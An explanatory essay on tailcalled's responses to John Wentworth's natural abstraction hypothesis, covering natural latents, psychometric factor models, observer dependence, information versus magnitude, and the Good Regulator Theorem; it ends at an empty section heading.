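# tailcalled's engagement with John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis

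## What does the natural abstraction hypothesis claim?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the physical world allows low-dimensional summaries of its parts, and that a wide range of minds, human or otherwise, will learn roughly the same summaries and use them as concepts. A summary is low-dimensional if it can be written down with a few numbers. For example, a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but for most purposes people need only its temperature and pressure.

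John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, developed the hypothesis. AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, covers Wentworth's attempts to understand agency in bacteria and financial markets as well as in machines. Wentworth developed much of the later mathematics with David Lorell.

The pseudonymous writer tailcalled, who posts on the forum LessWrong, has a background in psychometrics (the measurement of mental traits) and causal inference. In *Latent variables for prediction markets*, tailcalled proposed letting people bet on quantities that no one can observe directly, and built a working demonstration. Seven linked essays on statistics and causation followed in August 2024. One of them, *Latent variable models, network models, and linear diffusion of sparse lognormals*, contrasts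 general factors, which influence many observed variables in a similar way, with network models, in which the observed variables influence one another directly.

### The parts of the hypothesis

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, gives each part of the claim its own name and its own kind of experiment.

Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system carries all the information relevant "far away" from it. One could test this by simulating a realistic system in fine detail and measuring how many dimensions the far-reaching information has. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language, such as "tree" or "car". One could test this with the same simulation by checking whether the summaries it yields are recognisable. Convergence is the claim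 that many kinds of cognitive system learn and use approximately the same summaries. One could test this by training a predictor in a simulated world whose abstractions are known in advance, then looking for those abstractions inside the trained system.

Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims, and convergence as a more mathematical one that theorems should ideally settle. Any one of the three could be false even if the others are true. For example, a world might compress well into summaries that humans have never had words for.

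The main argument for abstractability is that science works at all. Billions of things, such as the phase of the moon, could conceivably affect the speed of a sled on a slope, yet experimenters get consistent results by controlling perhaps a dozen. In his slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth argues that something like the hypothesis has to be true fairly often for this to be possible. The argument is persuasive for sleds and gases, but less so for the social sciences, where controlling a dozen variables seldom makes predictions reliable.

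Wentworth cares about the hypothesis because human values concern trees and other people rather than quantum states, so an AI system with the same concepts should be easier to direct.

### Information relevant far away

"Far away" covers distance in time as well as in space. For example, the exact state of a sealed, insulated box of gas at noon is the position and velocity of every molecule. Collisions amplify the smallest uncertainty about where each molecule started, so this list soon becomes useless for predicting where any particular molecule will be. But the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume stay fixed, and they contain all the information the noon state provides about the box's exact state a day later. Pressure, volume and temperature provide the same information, because the ideal gas law lets one compute the number of molecules from them, and with it the energy.

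Wentworth generalised this in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Here the players are the states of the gas at successive moments. Each state gets its information about the start only through the state before it, so by a standard result called the data processing inequality, that information cannot grow from one stage to the next. Since it cannot fall below zero either, it levels off, and from then on each stage passes on practically everything it still has. Wentworth then shows that perfect transmission requires a deterministic constraint, meaning that some function of one stage equals some function of the next with probability 1, as when the energy of the gas stays the same over time. Information that no such constraint carries eventually disappears.

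Copying can preserve information even when no quantity is strictly conserved. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone cuts two strings to match the length of a first, then two more to match each of those, and so on, throwing out the originals. Every cut adds some error, so after many generations any single string's length is a poor estimate of the first's. But independent errors cancel in the average, which hardly changes from one late generation to the next and can still be used to estimate the original length.

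A commenter on *The Telephone Theorem* found the mathematics close to tautological, because it guarantees that information levels off but gives no way to find the quantities that carry it in a general system. The theorem also doesn't limit how many such quantities there are, and a system is abstractable only if there are few of them.

### The two conditions on a natural latent

The later version of the theory uses conditions on latent variables instead of distance. A latent variable is a quantity that people infer from observations it helps explain, rather than observe directly. One of tailcalled's examples is how well Ukraine's defence against Russia is going. No single event settles that, but traders can bet on indicators of it, such as whether Leopard tanks are in service by a certain date or whether Belarus invades from the north.

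A 2023 post, *Natural Latents: The Math*, makes the notion precise. A latent variable Λ over some observations X is a conditional distribution P(Λ | X), a rule that gives the probability of each value of Λ given X. Two people can agree on how often each value of X occurs but use different rules, and so have different latent variables.

A natural latent is a latent variable that meets two conditions, which are easiest to state for a pair of observations X₁ and X₂. The first is mediation. Once one knows Λ, the observations are independent, so that seeing one of them gives no further help in predicting the other:

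P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

The second condition is redundancy: one can still recover the latent variable after leaving out part of the observations. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use a strict form of it, in which each observation is enough by itself:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Λ must contain everything the observations share (mediation) and nothing else (redundancy). Temperature meets both conditions for well-separated chunks of gas at equilibrium in a fixed container. Any one chunk is enough to measure it, and given the temperature, the molecular details of one chunk provide no information about those of another.

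In practice interesting cases meet the conditions only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in the flip of a fair coin. The redundancy error is the entropy of Λ given a single observation, in other words the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing it:

H(Λ | X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ | X₂) ≤ ε

For mediation the error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It compares the true distribution with the one that perfect mediation would give:

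D( P(Λ, X₁, X₂) ‖ P(Λ) · P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ) ) ≤ ε

One can read this divergence as the average number of extra bits needed to encode the data as if X₁ and X₂ were independent given Λ.

### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose someone flips a coin 1,000 times without knowing its bias (the long-run fraction of heads). Let X₁ be the first 500 flips and X₂ the second 500. The bias is the obvious candidate for Λ.

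Mediation holds exactly. If someone doesn't know the bias, 400 heads in the first half is strong evidence that the second half will also contain about 400, but it is no evidence if they know that the bias is 0.8. Redundancy holds approximately. If the bias is p, the fraction of heads in 500 flips has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/500), which is at most about 0.022. Each half therefore gives the bias to within about 0.02, and the two estimates nearly agree.

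The observations are halves rather than single flips because one flip gives very little information about the bias. *Natural Latents: The Math* points out that no latent over two single flips is natural to a good approximation. The proven error bounds also get worse as the number of observations grows, which is another reason to group the flips into two large batches.

The exact number of heads in all 1,000 flips is also too detailed to substitute for the unknown bias, and it fails both conditions (the 2023 post makes the same point with a die). The halves are far from independent given the total, because anyone who knows the total and the first half's count can get the second half's count by subtraction. And neither half is enough to determine the total.

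The bias itself has a different problem, which is that no finite run of flips can determine all the decimals of a real number. Under the strict condition, the entropy left over is therefore infinite. Rounding the bias to the nearest tenth improves redundancy, because either half of the flips will then usually give the right rounded value. But the halves still share some information about where within that tenth the bias lies, so mediation is no longer exact, and coarser rounding weakens it further while improving redundancy.

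Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example uses a very coarse quantity, the median of a batch of coin flips, which is whether heads or tails came up more often. They imagine flipping a coin in two batches of 1,000 and treat every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. Someone who sees only the second batch is left with 0.058 bits of uncertainty, on average, about the median of the first. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair, because for any other coin the two medians almost certainly match.

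### What the 2025 theorem proves

In that example, the bias is a mediator and the median is a different variable that is (nearly) redundant. The paper's first theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable over the same observations. In the exact case, X₁ and X₂ are independent once the mediator's value is fixed, but f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) always agree because both equal the redundant variable. Independent quantities that always agree cannot vary, so the redundant variable has just one value for each value of the mediator. In the approximate case, the errors add up, with the redundancy error counted twice, and the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

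The main result applies this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. It rests on these assumptions:

- Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations X₁ and X₂. They may disagree about other things.
- They divide the data into X₁ and X₂ in the same way.
- Each agent's latent variable satisfies mediation, so it accounts for the whole of the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

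Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is a natural latent. If hers is natural, the guarantee follows from the first theorem, because Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is redundant. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's guarantee therefore requires her latent to be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

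Small errors in the conditions lead only to small errors in the translation. The result also addresses a worry that Wentworth and Lorell trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that two theories can make identical predictions with very different internal structures. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents over the same observations, each can compute the other's latents, so differences in internal structure can't block translation between them.

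However, the theorem relies heavily on its assumptions. Real agents seldom agree exactly on their predictions, and the theorem does not explain why they would divide the data in the same way. It also does not cover an agent whose latent variable explains only part of the dependence. If Bob records only whether the coin looks bent, the theorem does not guarantee that Alice can recover her rounded bias from his record.

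Wentworth and Lorell's March 2025 draft used a weaker redundancy condition, that leaving out any one observation should lose no information about the latent. It therefore needed an additional assumption, that Alice's and Bob's latents are independent given the observations. The September version doesn't need that assumption because it requires each observation to determine the latent, but this stricter condition excludes the exact bias of the coin, and only rounded versions of the bias can qualify. Under the March condition, if the flips are split into two equal halves, the exact bias has an error of about half a bit however many flips there are, because the second half doubles the data and so halves the variance of the estimate.

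Natural latents also do not always exist. An exact natural latent exists only if a deterministic constraint links the observations and they are independent given its value. This is the kind of constraint that carried information down the line in the telephone argument.

The theorem establishes only what agents could translate, so Wentworth and Lorell rely on an intuition to argue for convergence, the claim about what agents will in fact learn. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the observations, so a predictor with limited memory or bandwidth has reason to keep it and drop the rest. Wentworth's Gooder Regulator Theorem, which concerns when a system has to model its environment, lends this some support. A natural latent is also the largest variable that is redundant across the observations, which makes it useful to a system that has to handle missing inputs.

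As evidence, they cite that babies learn words from a handful of examples, that neural networks contain structure people can interpret, and that engineers can merge separately trained networks with some success. This makes it likely that concepts converge to a considerable degree, but it doesn't test whether the shared concepts satisfy the mathematical conditions of mediation and redundancy. The agents would also still have to work out which of their words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world.

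## How do natural latents compare with the latent variables of psychometrics?

Psychologists have used latent variables since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed a general ability to explain why pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Wentworth and Lorell would like to rigorously justify the choice of concepts in scientific models, including the factor models of psychology. The mathematics of factor models and natural latents is very similar. The main difference is that psychologists often regard a factor as a cause of what they measure, while the definition of a natural latent concerns only probabilities.

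### The one-factor model

The simplest factor model has one latent variable F behind several observed variables, called indicators:

X_i = a_i · F + e_i

X_i might be a person's score on the i-th of several ability tests. The loading a_i is the strength of F's influence on that score, and e_i is everything specific to that test, including luck on the day. Psychologists usually scale F and each X_i to have a variance of 1, which makes a_i equal to the correlation between X_i and F. The model assumes that the e_i are independent of F and of one another.

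Mediation follows directly from this assumption, because only the e_i can still vary once one knows F. Redundancy is harder to get. If every loading is 0.7, F accounts for 0.7² = 0.49 of the variance in each indicator, so any single indicator leaves about half of the variance in F unexplained. Averaging helps, since the e_i partly cancel. The reliability of an average is the share of its variance that comes from F, and for k such indicators it is:

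0.49k / (1 + 0.49(k − 1))

| Indicators | Reliability of the average | Information about F lost by leaving one out | How often two halves agree on whether F is above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.29 bits | 66% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.035 bits | 86% |
| 200 | 0.995 | 0.004 bits | 95% |

The last two columns assume normal distributions. With twenty indicators, leaving one out loses very little information about F, so the weaker form of redundancy holds fairly well. The strict form is harder to satisfy, because each half of the data must give the latent by itself. For about one person in seven, two sets of ten indicators give different answers even to the coarse question of whether the person is above or below average on F. By this standard, a twenty-item test is a much poorer natural latent than the temperature of a gas, where even a tiny volume contains billions of molecules.

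A factor of this kind cannot be an exact natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if a distribution gives every combination of values a nonzero probability, it has an exact natural latent only when the variables are independent. Normal distributions allow every combination of scores, however unlikely.

The average of the indicators cannot replace F as a natural latent, because the average and nineteen of the scores determine the twentieth. The exact number of heads failed for the same reason. tailcalled (2022) makes a related point in *Framing Practicum*, in an exercise on general factors whose format tailcalled credits to Wentworth. The average can stand in for the factor for many purposes, but the factor is the process that the indicators share, and it may have effects that nobody has measured.

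tailcalled's own application of these models is to prediction markets. In *Latent variables for prediction markets*, one example is the question of when AI will code better than people. The indicators include a benchmark result, a programming competition, a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and a halving of the number of software engineers. Traders can bet on the latent variable itself or on how closely an indicator follows it. tailcalled recommends at least three indicators, because two cannot fix the loadings: a correlation of 0.49 could come from loadings of 0.7 and 0.7, or equally from 0.98 and 0.5. In a later review of the proposal, tailcalled was "somewhat less excited" about it, having come to doubt the value of eliciting information as such.

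### Correlation without a common cause

A factor model can fit the data well even if F causes nothing. Variables may be correlated because they influence one another, as when poor sleep makes someone anxious and the anxiety then keeps them awake. Network models describe correlations this way.

Sometimes no data on the indicators can distinguish the two. Any two of the twenty indicators above have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Now suppose there is no factor and every variable is directly linked to every other, but so weakly that any two have a correlation of only 0.05 when the other eighteen are held fixed. Indirect links through those eighteen bring the overall correlation between any two back to 0.49. If the distributions are normal, both models give every set of scores the same probability.

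The common-factor and network models predict different effects of interventions, though. If a common factor produces the correlations, raising one indicator from outside leaves the rest unchanged, whereas in the network the rest rise too. A clinician deciding whether to treat a patient's sleep or look for a deeper disorder needs to know which model applies.

Finding a natural latent over the indicators is not evidence that they have a separate common cause, because mutual influence can also produce one, and the rule for inferring the latent from the data is the same in both models. Temperature is both a natural latent and a result of mutual influence. Wentworth and Lorell use it as a standard example of a natural latent, and tailcalled uses it as an example of mutual interaction, since the parts of an object come to have similar temperatures by exchanging heat.

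Psychometricians distinguish reflective models, in which the latent variable causes the indicators, from formative models, in which the indicators make up the latent variable. In *Causal inference and constructed measures*, VanderWeele (2020) proposes a causal interpretation of the associations between test scores and outcomes that applies to both kinds of model.

Researchers can also bring in evidence from outside the set of indicators. If some outside variable Z is related to the indicators only through F, its covariance with each one must be proportional to that indicator's loading:

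Cov(X_i, Z) = a_i · Cov(F, Z)

A gene that affected only one ability would break this pattern. *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis* (VanderWeele, 2024) cites a statistical test, developed by VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, that can reject the structural interpretation of a factor model. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because a network of variables would also pass if an outside influence acted on all of them to a similar degree.

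### Why tailcalled still defends general factors

tailcalled knows the network objection well but thinks people often give it too much weight. The practicum's main example of a general factor is ageing, which weakens muscles and immune systems and raises the risk of cancer. Exercise improves some of these outcomes without reversing ageing itself, so someone who confuses the factor with its effects will expect too much from exercise. As for how real the factor is, tailcalled cites an overview by Wentworth which traces ageing to a small core of causes, mainly related to reactive oxygen species, a group of chemically reactive molecules.

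tailcalled gives several reasons why a network may still behave as if it had a general factor. A few of its variables may drive most of the rest, or something may control how strongly they all interact. And when a large number of similar variables influence one another, no single one has much effect, while anything that acts on many of them at once carries through. The parts of an object left outdoors exchange heat with each other, but the sun and the surrounding air determine most of the temperature.

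To check the last argument with numbers, suppose each variable receives its own random push with a standard deviation of 1, and all of them receive a shared push with a standard deviation of 0.3. Across 20 variables, the average of the separate pushes has a standard deviation of 1/√20, or about 0.22, not far below that of the shared push. Across 1,000 variables it is about 0.03, so the shared push dominates.

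However, this only works if there is a shared push and the interactions are roughly additive. In a piece of magnetised iron, neighbouring atoms line up, and chance fluctuations can decide which way they all point. You can read the direction from any sizeable part of the piece, yet it need not have a common cause outside the atoms. tailcalled allows for such cases, noting that the argument may fail when interactions are nonlinear or when distributions have long tails, meaning extreme values are fairly common.

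The same view appears in tailcalled's comments on general intelligence, or g, the factor that psychologists infer from the positive correlations between mental tests. The comments respond to *Factors of mental and physical abilities* (dynomight, 2021), a statistical analysis of such correlations. According to tailcalled, people variously regard g as an artefact of testing, a convenient summary of abilities that reinforce one another, the sum of many causes that each affect a wide range of abilities, or a single biological quantity. tailcalled defended a position between the last two, but agreed that a strong version of the single-quantity view is implausible.

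Both writers agreed that factor analysis alone cannot prove that g is a cause. tailcalled relied on other evidence, including a genetic study that looked for variants whose effects on different tests were proportional to the tests' loadings on g. This is the right kind of evidence, but tailcalled was unsure whether the study had enough statistical power to detect departures from proportionality.

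In another discussion, tailcalled defended the use of predictive categories as causes. The post under discussion had argued that "climate" and "personality" only label regularities, and that treating them as causes leads people to imagine interventions they cannot perform. tailcalled replied that a counterfactual doesn't need to be an intervention anyone could carry out. Personality can also predict behaviour without any circularity:

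behaviour at time 1 ← personality → behaviour at time 2

In this diagram, the two behaviours are correlated because personality affects both, though neither behaviour causes the other. The idea is coherent, but the diagram isn't evidence that it is true. Behaviour on one day may also directly affect behaviour on the next, for example through habit. tailcalled says that adding shared causes together into one variable works best when they affect the outcomes uniformly enough.

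In the 2024 essay on factor and network models, tailcalled combines the two, describing reality as a network in which some variables, or collections of them, act as general factors. tailcalled agrees with network modellers that clinicians often try to stabilise sleep directly, but points out that nobody could stop global warming by freezing large amounts of ice and shipping it where it was needed. tailcalled also claims that a general factor must connect reality to observation, because a single light ray entering the eye doesn't identify the object it came from.

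These texts bear on Wentworth's hypothesis only by implication. If the combined picture is right, natural latents should be common, since anything with uniform effects on many observations nearly meets both conditions. But changing the world, rather than predicting it, would still require finding out how each latent arises.

### Which variables to start from

Just as a factor depends on which tests a psychologist puts in the battery, a natural latent depends on how someone divides the world into observations. Reviewers of Wentworth's work raised this as an objection to his definitions. He answered that the local causal structure of the universe strongly favours some ways of dividing it. For example, it would make no sense to use variables that each mix the states of five distant patches of space. Within one patch, the choice of variables doesn't matter, because the patch carries the same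 information however one describes it.

One reviewer objected that physicists often describe a set of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it, and that each of these variables depends on all the particles. This is a good counterexample to any simple ban on non-local variables, though Wentworth could reply that the particles' own positions are still the more basic description.

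Locality helps less in psychometrics. tailcalled applies it loosely, locating ageing or g in an individual person and expecting the effects to come from there. That separates one person from another, but all of a patient's symptoms have the same location. It is unclear whether "poor sleep" and "fatigue" should count as two observations or one. Wentworth's answer also concerns only the choice of observations, so it does not address the network objection.

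### What an observer can sense

In February 2024 Wentworth discussed a related form of dependence with Martín Soto, who published the conversation on the AI Alignment Forum as *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*. Soto (2024) suggested that pressure is a useful abstraction only because people care about large-scale patterns. Someone who cared about the exact position of one particle would have no use for it.

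Wentworth disagreed, arguing that because the motion of a gas is chaotic, an observer who wants to know the particle's later position can't predict it any better than pressure, volume and temperature allow, unless they have extremely precise measurements. Soto objected that knowing the pressure gives essentially no information about where the particle is, so tracking the pressure wouldn't help. Wentworth replied that observers don't get to choose what to track, because their observations limit what they can distinguish, and that they can only choose how much of that information to throw away.

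Soto concluded that observers with different senses may have different natural abstractions, and Wentworth agreed. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a later post, independently discusses many of the same ideas.

For a gas, this concession weakens the hypothesis only slightly. Errors in the measured positions grow exponentially, so each additional decimal place of precision extends useful prediction by only a fixed amount of time. Observers with very different instruments would therefore soon have to rely on the same few quantities.

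Wentworth also thought that general intelligence would reduce the differences. When players learn late in a game what counts as winning, they benefit from gathering resources and information early, which favors learning many abstractions. Soto added that agents can extend their senses, as people do when they build thermal cameras. Soto found the expected convergence reasonable but wanted more quantitative arguments for it, and the conversation includes no measurement of its extent.

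### A disputed concept

tailcalled then raised a case in the comments where observers differ much more. The concept was autogynephilia, which tailcalled defined as a sexual interest in being a woman. tailcalled and Zack M. Davis, another LessWrong writer, had been disagreeing about whether it is a natural abstraction, and tailcalled wanted to know what Wentworth meant by the term.

According to tailcalled, the trait is not a natural abstraction, because most people who have it keep it private. Others cannot tell who has it, so they cannot learn a model of how it works. People who do discuss it encounter it in particular contexts and confuse it with about six other things, such as political views on gender.

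In the theory's terms, this is an argument about redundancy. If the trait leaves little evidence in public behaviour, an outsider's observations cannot determine it. But the argument shows only that the trait is not a natural latent over public behaviour, and it might well be one over a set of honest private answers.

Wentworth answered with the example of a tree species' consensus genome, which shows that one can know a latent variable exists without knowing its value. Long before anyone could sequence DNA, people could work out that something carried the information that made these trees so similar and able to interbreed. Given the consensus sequence and some background knowledge, the individual trees are approximately independent, and any moderately large sample of them is enough to estimate the sequence.

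The distinction is sound, and tailcalled accepted it. tailcalled had used a similar example when discussing predictive categories, where DNA was the hidden essence that earlier people had rightly suspected. But the early botanists could see that the trees resembled each other, and this resemblance was their evidence for a hidden carrier. Outsiders may lack even this evidence for a private trait. The trees' cells also contained the genome long before botanists could recover it from anything they could observe. Wentworth's example therefore works best if new instruments count as extending what an observer can sense. An anonymous survey is such an instrument, and tailcalled had been using surveys to study the trait.

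Davis objected to tailcalled's argument, using another tree as an example. The whitebark pine, *Pinus albicaulis*, grows as a sprawling shrub at high altitude and as an upright tree in milder places. Davis imagined that many people disliked the shrubs and used the species name as an insult, not realising that other species can take the same form or that many whitebark pines grow upright. Their ignorance wouldn't make the species a less natural category, because anyone who examined more than overall shape would need the concept to explain what whitebark pines have in common.

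tailcalled replied that this is fine for the handful of people who look that closely. But a whitebark pine has visible features by which anyone can learn to identify it, whereas the trait has none outside private settings. Since Davis and others were addressing a wide audience, tailcalled thought they should choose concepts that the audience could also learn to apply.

Davis has the stronger argument about the definition, because a latent variable can be natural over a rich set of observations even if most people never make them. tailcalled's reply is mainly about communication, where it is more convincing. Wentworth and Lorell's later theorem guarantees translation only between agents who make the same predictions about the same observations, and a specialist and a lay audience may not share the relevant observations.

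tailcalled's answer to Wentworth raises a different difficulty. People look at several distinct conditions, tailcalled argued, and in each case they correctly infer that something must be making the members alike. But that something varies from one condition to the next. Autogynephilia is typically among the causes, though often not the most important one, and people give the whole set a single name.

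In the factor model, the close equivalent is a case where the indicators depend on several factors at once. In the comments on the practicum, tailcalled explained that fitting a single factor to such data gives a weighted combination of the real ones. This is often good enough for prediction, but it can mislead in comparisons between groups whose scores come from very different combinations. Psychometricians check for this with tests of measurement invariance, which examine whether the indicators relate to the factor in the same way in every group. Whether several conditions share one name here is therefore an empirical question. tailcalled referred to survey work to support the wider argument but gave no figures in these comments.

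## Does information pick out the structure that matters?

Wentworth and Lorell measure both mediation and redundancy in bits, so a bit about a scratch on a car counts as much as a bit about whether its brakes work. In August 2024 tailcalled argued that models built to capture information track far too much and give too little weight to rare, large things. In tailcalled's terms, these models miss magnitude, meaning how large a thing or its effect is, as opposed to how much information it carries.

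Most of this argument bears on the natural abstraction hypothesis only by implication. It is aimed at a view of agents that tailcalled considers common on LessWrong, in which an agent takes in information, updates a Bayesian model and picks the highest-scoring action. Only the causal backbone conjecture, which came last, is a direct response to Wentworth.

### Cubes and their scratches

In *Rationalists are missing a core piece for agent-like structure* (2024), tailcalled imagines modelling videos of solid cubes. People usually want to know how the cubes move, which takes only twelve numbers per cube, for its position, orientation, velocity and spin. But the videos also show scratches and complicated lighting, which may contain more information than the motion does. A model that tries to capture all the information one frame carries about the next will have to use much of its capacity on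 these details.

The scratches are physically tiny. On a cube 10 centimetres across, a scratch 5 centimetres long, 0.2 millimetres wide and 0.1 millimetres deep displaces about a millionth of the material.

The conditions on a natural latent don't exclude the scratches. Let X₁ and X₂ be two stretches of video of the same cubes. A lasting scratch appears in both, so it can be recovered from either stretch, as redundancy requires. Mediation requires the latent to include the scratch, because otherwise the scratches in the first stretch would still help to predict those in the second. If someone picks the cubes up and throws them again between the two stretches, the scratches carry over but the motion doesn't, so a natural latent would include the scratches and leave out where the cubes are going.

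Wentworth and Lorell themselves describe a similar case in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), an object that exists only on a television screen. Viewers can still learn about it, for example by predicting that a shiny spot will remain or by discovering a scratch.

Using a different cube for each observation would remove the scratches from the latent, leaving only what cubes have in common. That helps someone who wants the general concept of a cube, but not someone who wants to predict where these particular cubes will land.

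A commenter suggested that a model could learn what matters by acting, much as people learn about cubes by stacking them and knocking them over. tailcalled replied that actions can also cause scratches, and that predicting future states still includes predicting the scratches in them. Acting helps a model compare sizes, but tailcalled suspected that it would also need an explicit bias towards getting large things right.

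tailcalled's suggestion is to look for a representation that correlates with the energy of the system. The trouble is that a neural network trained on pictures has no true energy values to learn from, and tailcalled calls the idea unproven. People may manage because they exert force with their muscles and take in energy as food, so their contact with the world involves more than information.

The commenters did not point out, though, that energy is an imperfect guide to importance. A hairline crack in an aircraft wing may displace no more material than a scratch, but it can bring the aircraft down. If magnitude means physical size, a model that prioritises magnitude will miss the crack. But if it means the size of the effect, the model has to predict what the crack can do before it can rank it.

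tailcalled tested the rule "bigger = more important" on the language model Llama-8b, in experiments posted to *tailcalled's shortform*. As the model produces text, its layers add vectors to a running list of 4,096 numbers. tailcalled broke these additions down into independent directions, ranked them by size, and removed them one at a time to see how this changed the probability that the model gave to its original answer. Larger directions tended to matter more, with clear exceptions. When tailcalled kept only the top-ranked directions, ranking by size restored reasonable performance much sooner than ranking by the effect of removing each direction alone. This is modest support for magnitude, because the comparison used a single prompt and a coding error left part of each layer's output out of the analysis.

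### Common effects and large ones

tailcalled made the argument statistically in an essay published a week before the one about cubes. Its example is an engineer who monitors how well some servers are running. The earlier *Blessed information, garbage information, cursed information* (2024) has a similar engineer, who searches millions of lines of server log for the few that could explain a customer's complaint.

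Let X be the true quantity, P the engineer's reading of it, and E the error. tailcalled assumes that the error is proportional to X. Much smaller errors would be negligible, and if they were much larger the engineer would choose a better indicator. Relative errors are then what count, so that predicting 10 when the truth is 20 is a worse miss than predicting 110 when the truth is 120. Taking logarithms turns the proportional error into an additive one:

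log P = log X + log E

Now take a subgroup of N cases, such as the patients with a particular disease, in which X is higher by β:

log P = log(X + β) + log E = log X + log(1 + β/X) + log E

The subgroup differs from the norm by log(1 + β/X). Averaging over N cases divides the noise by √N, so the signal, measured in standard errors, is:

log(1 + β/X) · √N / sd(log E)

For tailcalled, however, the subgroup's importance is something like its total effect, βN.

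Suppose X is 10 and log E has a standard deviation of 1, using natural logarithms. An effect of 1 on a million cases gives a signal of about 95 and an importance of 1,000,000. An effect of 1,000,000 on four cases gives a signal of about 23 but an importance of 4,000,000. Doubling the second signal would take sixteen cases or an effect about 100,000 times as large.

Both signals are very strong, so a statistician would detect either subgroup. The rare one is also easy to rank correctly, because its four cases are enough to estimate β to within a factor of about 2.7 either way, so its importance is at least 1.5 million. tailcalled accepts that a single subgroup would probably cause no trouble. But with hundreds of thousands of them, anyone who works through them in order of signal will meet many trivial ones before reaching those that matter. In this example, a subgroup of a million cases would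 rank above the rare one by signal even with a seventeenth of its importance.

The formula doesn't always favour common effects, however. These subgroups all have an importance of 4,000,000:

| Effect β | Cases N | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 400,000,000 | 20 |
| 1 | 4,000,000 | 191 |
| 40 | 100,000 | 509 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 292 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 23 |

For a given importance, the signal is strongest when β is about four times X. Above that point, tailcalled is right that a statistician would underrate rare, large effects, but below it the statistician would underrate tiny effects spread over enormous numbers of cases. Using βN to measure importance is also debatable. If X is income, and an extra pound matters less to someone who is already rich, the logarithm of income may be closer to what people care about.

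A reader asked for a worked example or simulation in which the usual analysis gives wrong answers. tailcalled had considered one, but thought a complete simulation would be very long and rely on ideas from essays still to come. A simpler one might look arbitrary, since different distributions would give different results. This leaves open how often real data contain very many subgroups, a few of them with enormous effects, as the argument requires.

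The argument does apply to the way Wentworth and Lorell measure error. If a latent variable ignores a disaster that strikes on one day in a million, the omission adds at most about 0.00002 bits to the mediation error, however bad the disaster is. In a comment, tailcalled rejected all such measures, writing that most people think the right notion of approximation is something like the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but that information-based definitions "don't work". That goes too far, because such a measure works well for deciding whether two agents can translate each other's concepts, though not for deciding which concepts are worth translating.

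### How much does an agent have to model?

Wentworth has a formal argument that some agents need to keep a great deal of information. His *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) revises a well-known result by Conant and Ashby, who claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that controls an outcome, as a thermostat controls the temperature of a room. Wentworth objected that Conant and Ashby's definition of a model was too weak, since it covers a regulator that merely copies the system's state to its output.

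In Wentworth's version, which readers came to call the Gooder Regulator Theorem, an agent gets information in two rounds. It first sees data X about a system S and stores something in its memory, M. Later it sees further data Y, which determine the task, and it chooses an action using only M and Y. The theorem makes four assumptions:

- The agent acts optimally, meaning that it maximises expected utility.
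- Information arrives in more than one round, so the agent has to carry some of it forward.
- Memory is costly, so the agent stores as little as it can while still acting optimally.
- The set of tasks is rich enough. Whenever two values of X would justify different beliefs about S, the best action differs in at least one possible task.

Under these assumptions, M must be equivalent to P(S | X), the probabilities the agent should assign to the states of the system after seeing X. If two values of X justify the same beliefs, the best strategy is the same for both, so storing the difference would waste memory. If they justify different beliefs, some task will require different actions, so M must be different for each value.

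For example, suppose an agent watches 101 flips of a coin whose bias could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, and can later bet on the next flip. Recording the flips in order takes 101 bits. If the bet could come at any odds, the agent needs to remember only the number of heads, which takes just under 7 bits. If it knows that the bet will be at even odds, it needs only one bit, for whether heads or tails came up more often.

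The agent remembers more in the first case because it doesn't yet know which bet it will face. Wentworth uses the same reasoning in his remark to Soto about players who learn late what counts as winning.

tailcalled's reply concerns the fourth assumption. The idea of a sufficiently rich set of tasks had always seemed "a bit fishy", but tailcalled at first set the doubt aside, thinking that the need to generalise might supply the richness. The work on magnitude changed tailcalled's mind. No agent could keep everything that might matter to some conceivable task, and one that tried would be overwhelmed by information.

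This is a good objection to applying the theorem to the whole world, though not to the theorem itself. With a coin, S is a single number and a few bits are enough. If S includes the scratches on every cube, a rich set of tasks would have to include tasks that depend on each scratch, and real agents don't face such a set.

The assumption is also hard to do without. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that Conant and Ashby's theorem and its simpler variants may help characterise an agent's behaviour but reveal nothing about its structure. Wentworth reaches his conclusion about what is in memory by adding the later round of information and the rich set of tasks.

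A weaker version of the hypothesis might still hold. One commenter on Wentworth's post suggested that a neural network will store information about the aspects of the world that its training has made relevant. A network trained on varied tasks would then keep several abstractions, though not all of them. tailcalled's objection doesn't rule this out, but it raises the question of which aspects training will make relevant.

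### The causal backbone conjecture

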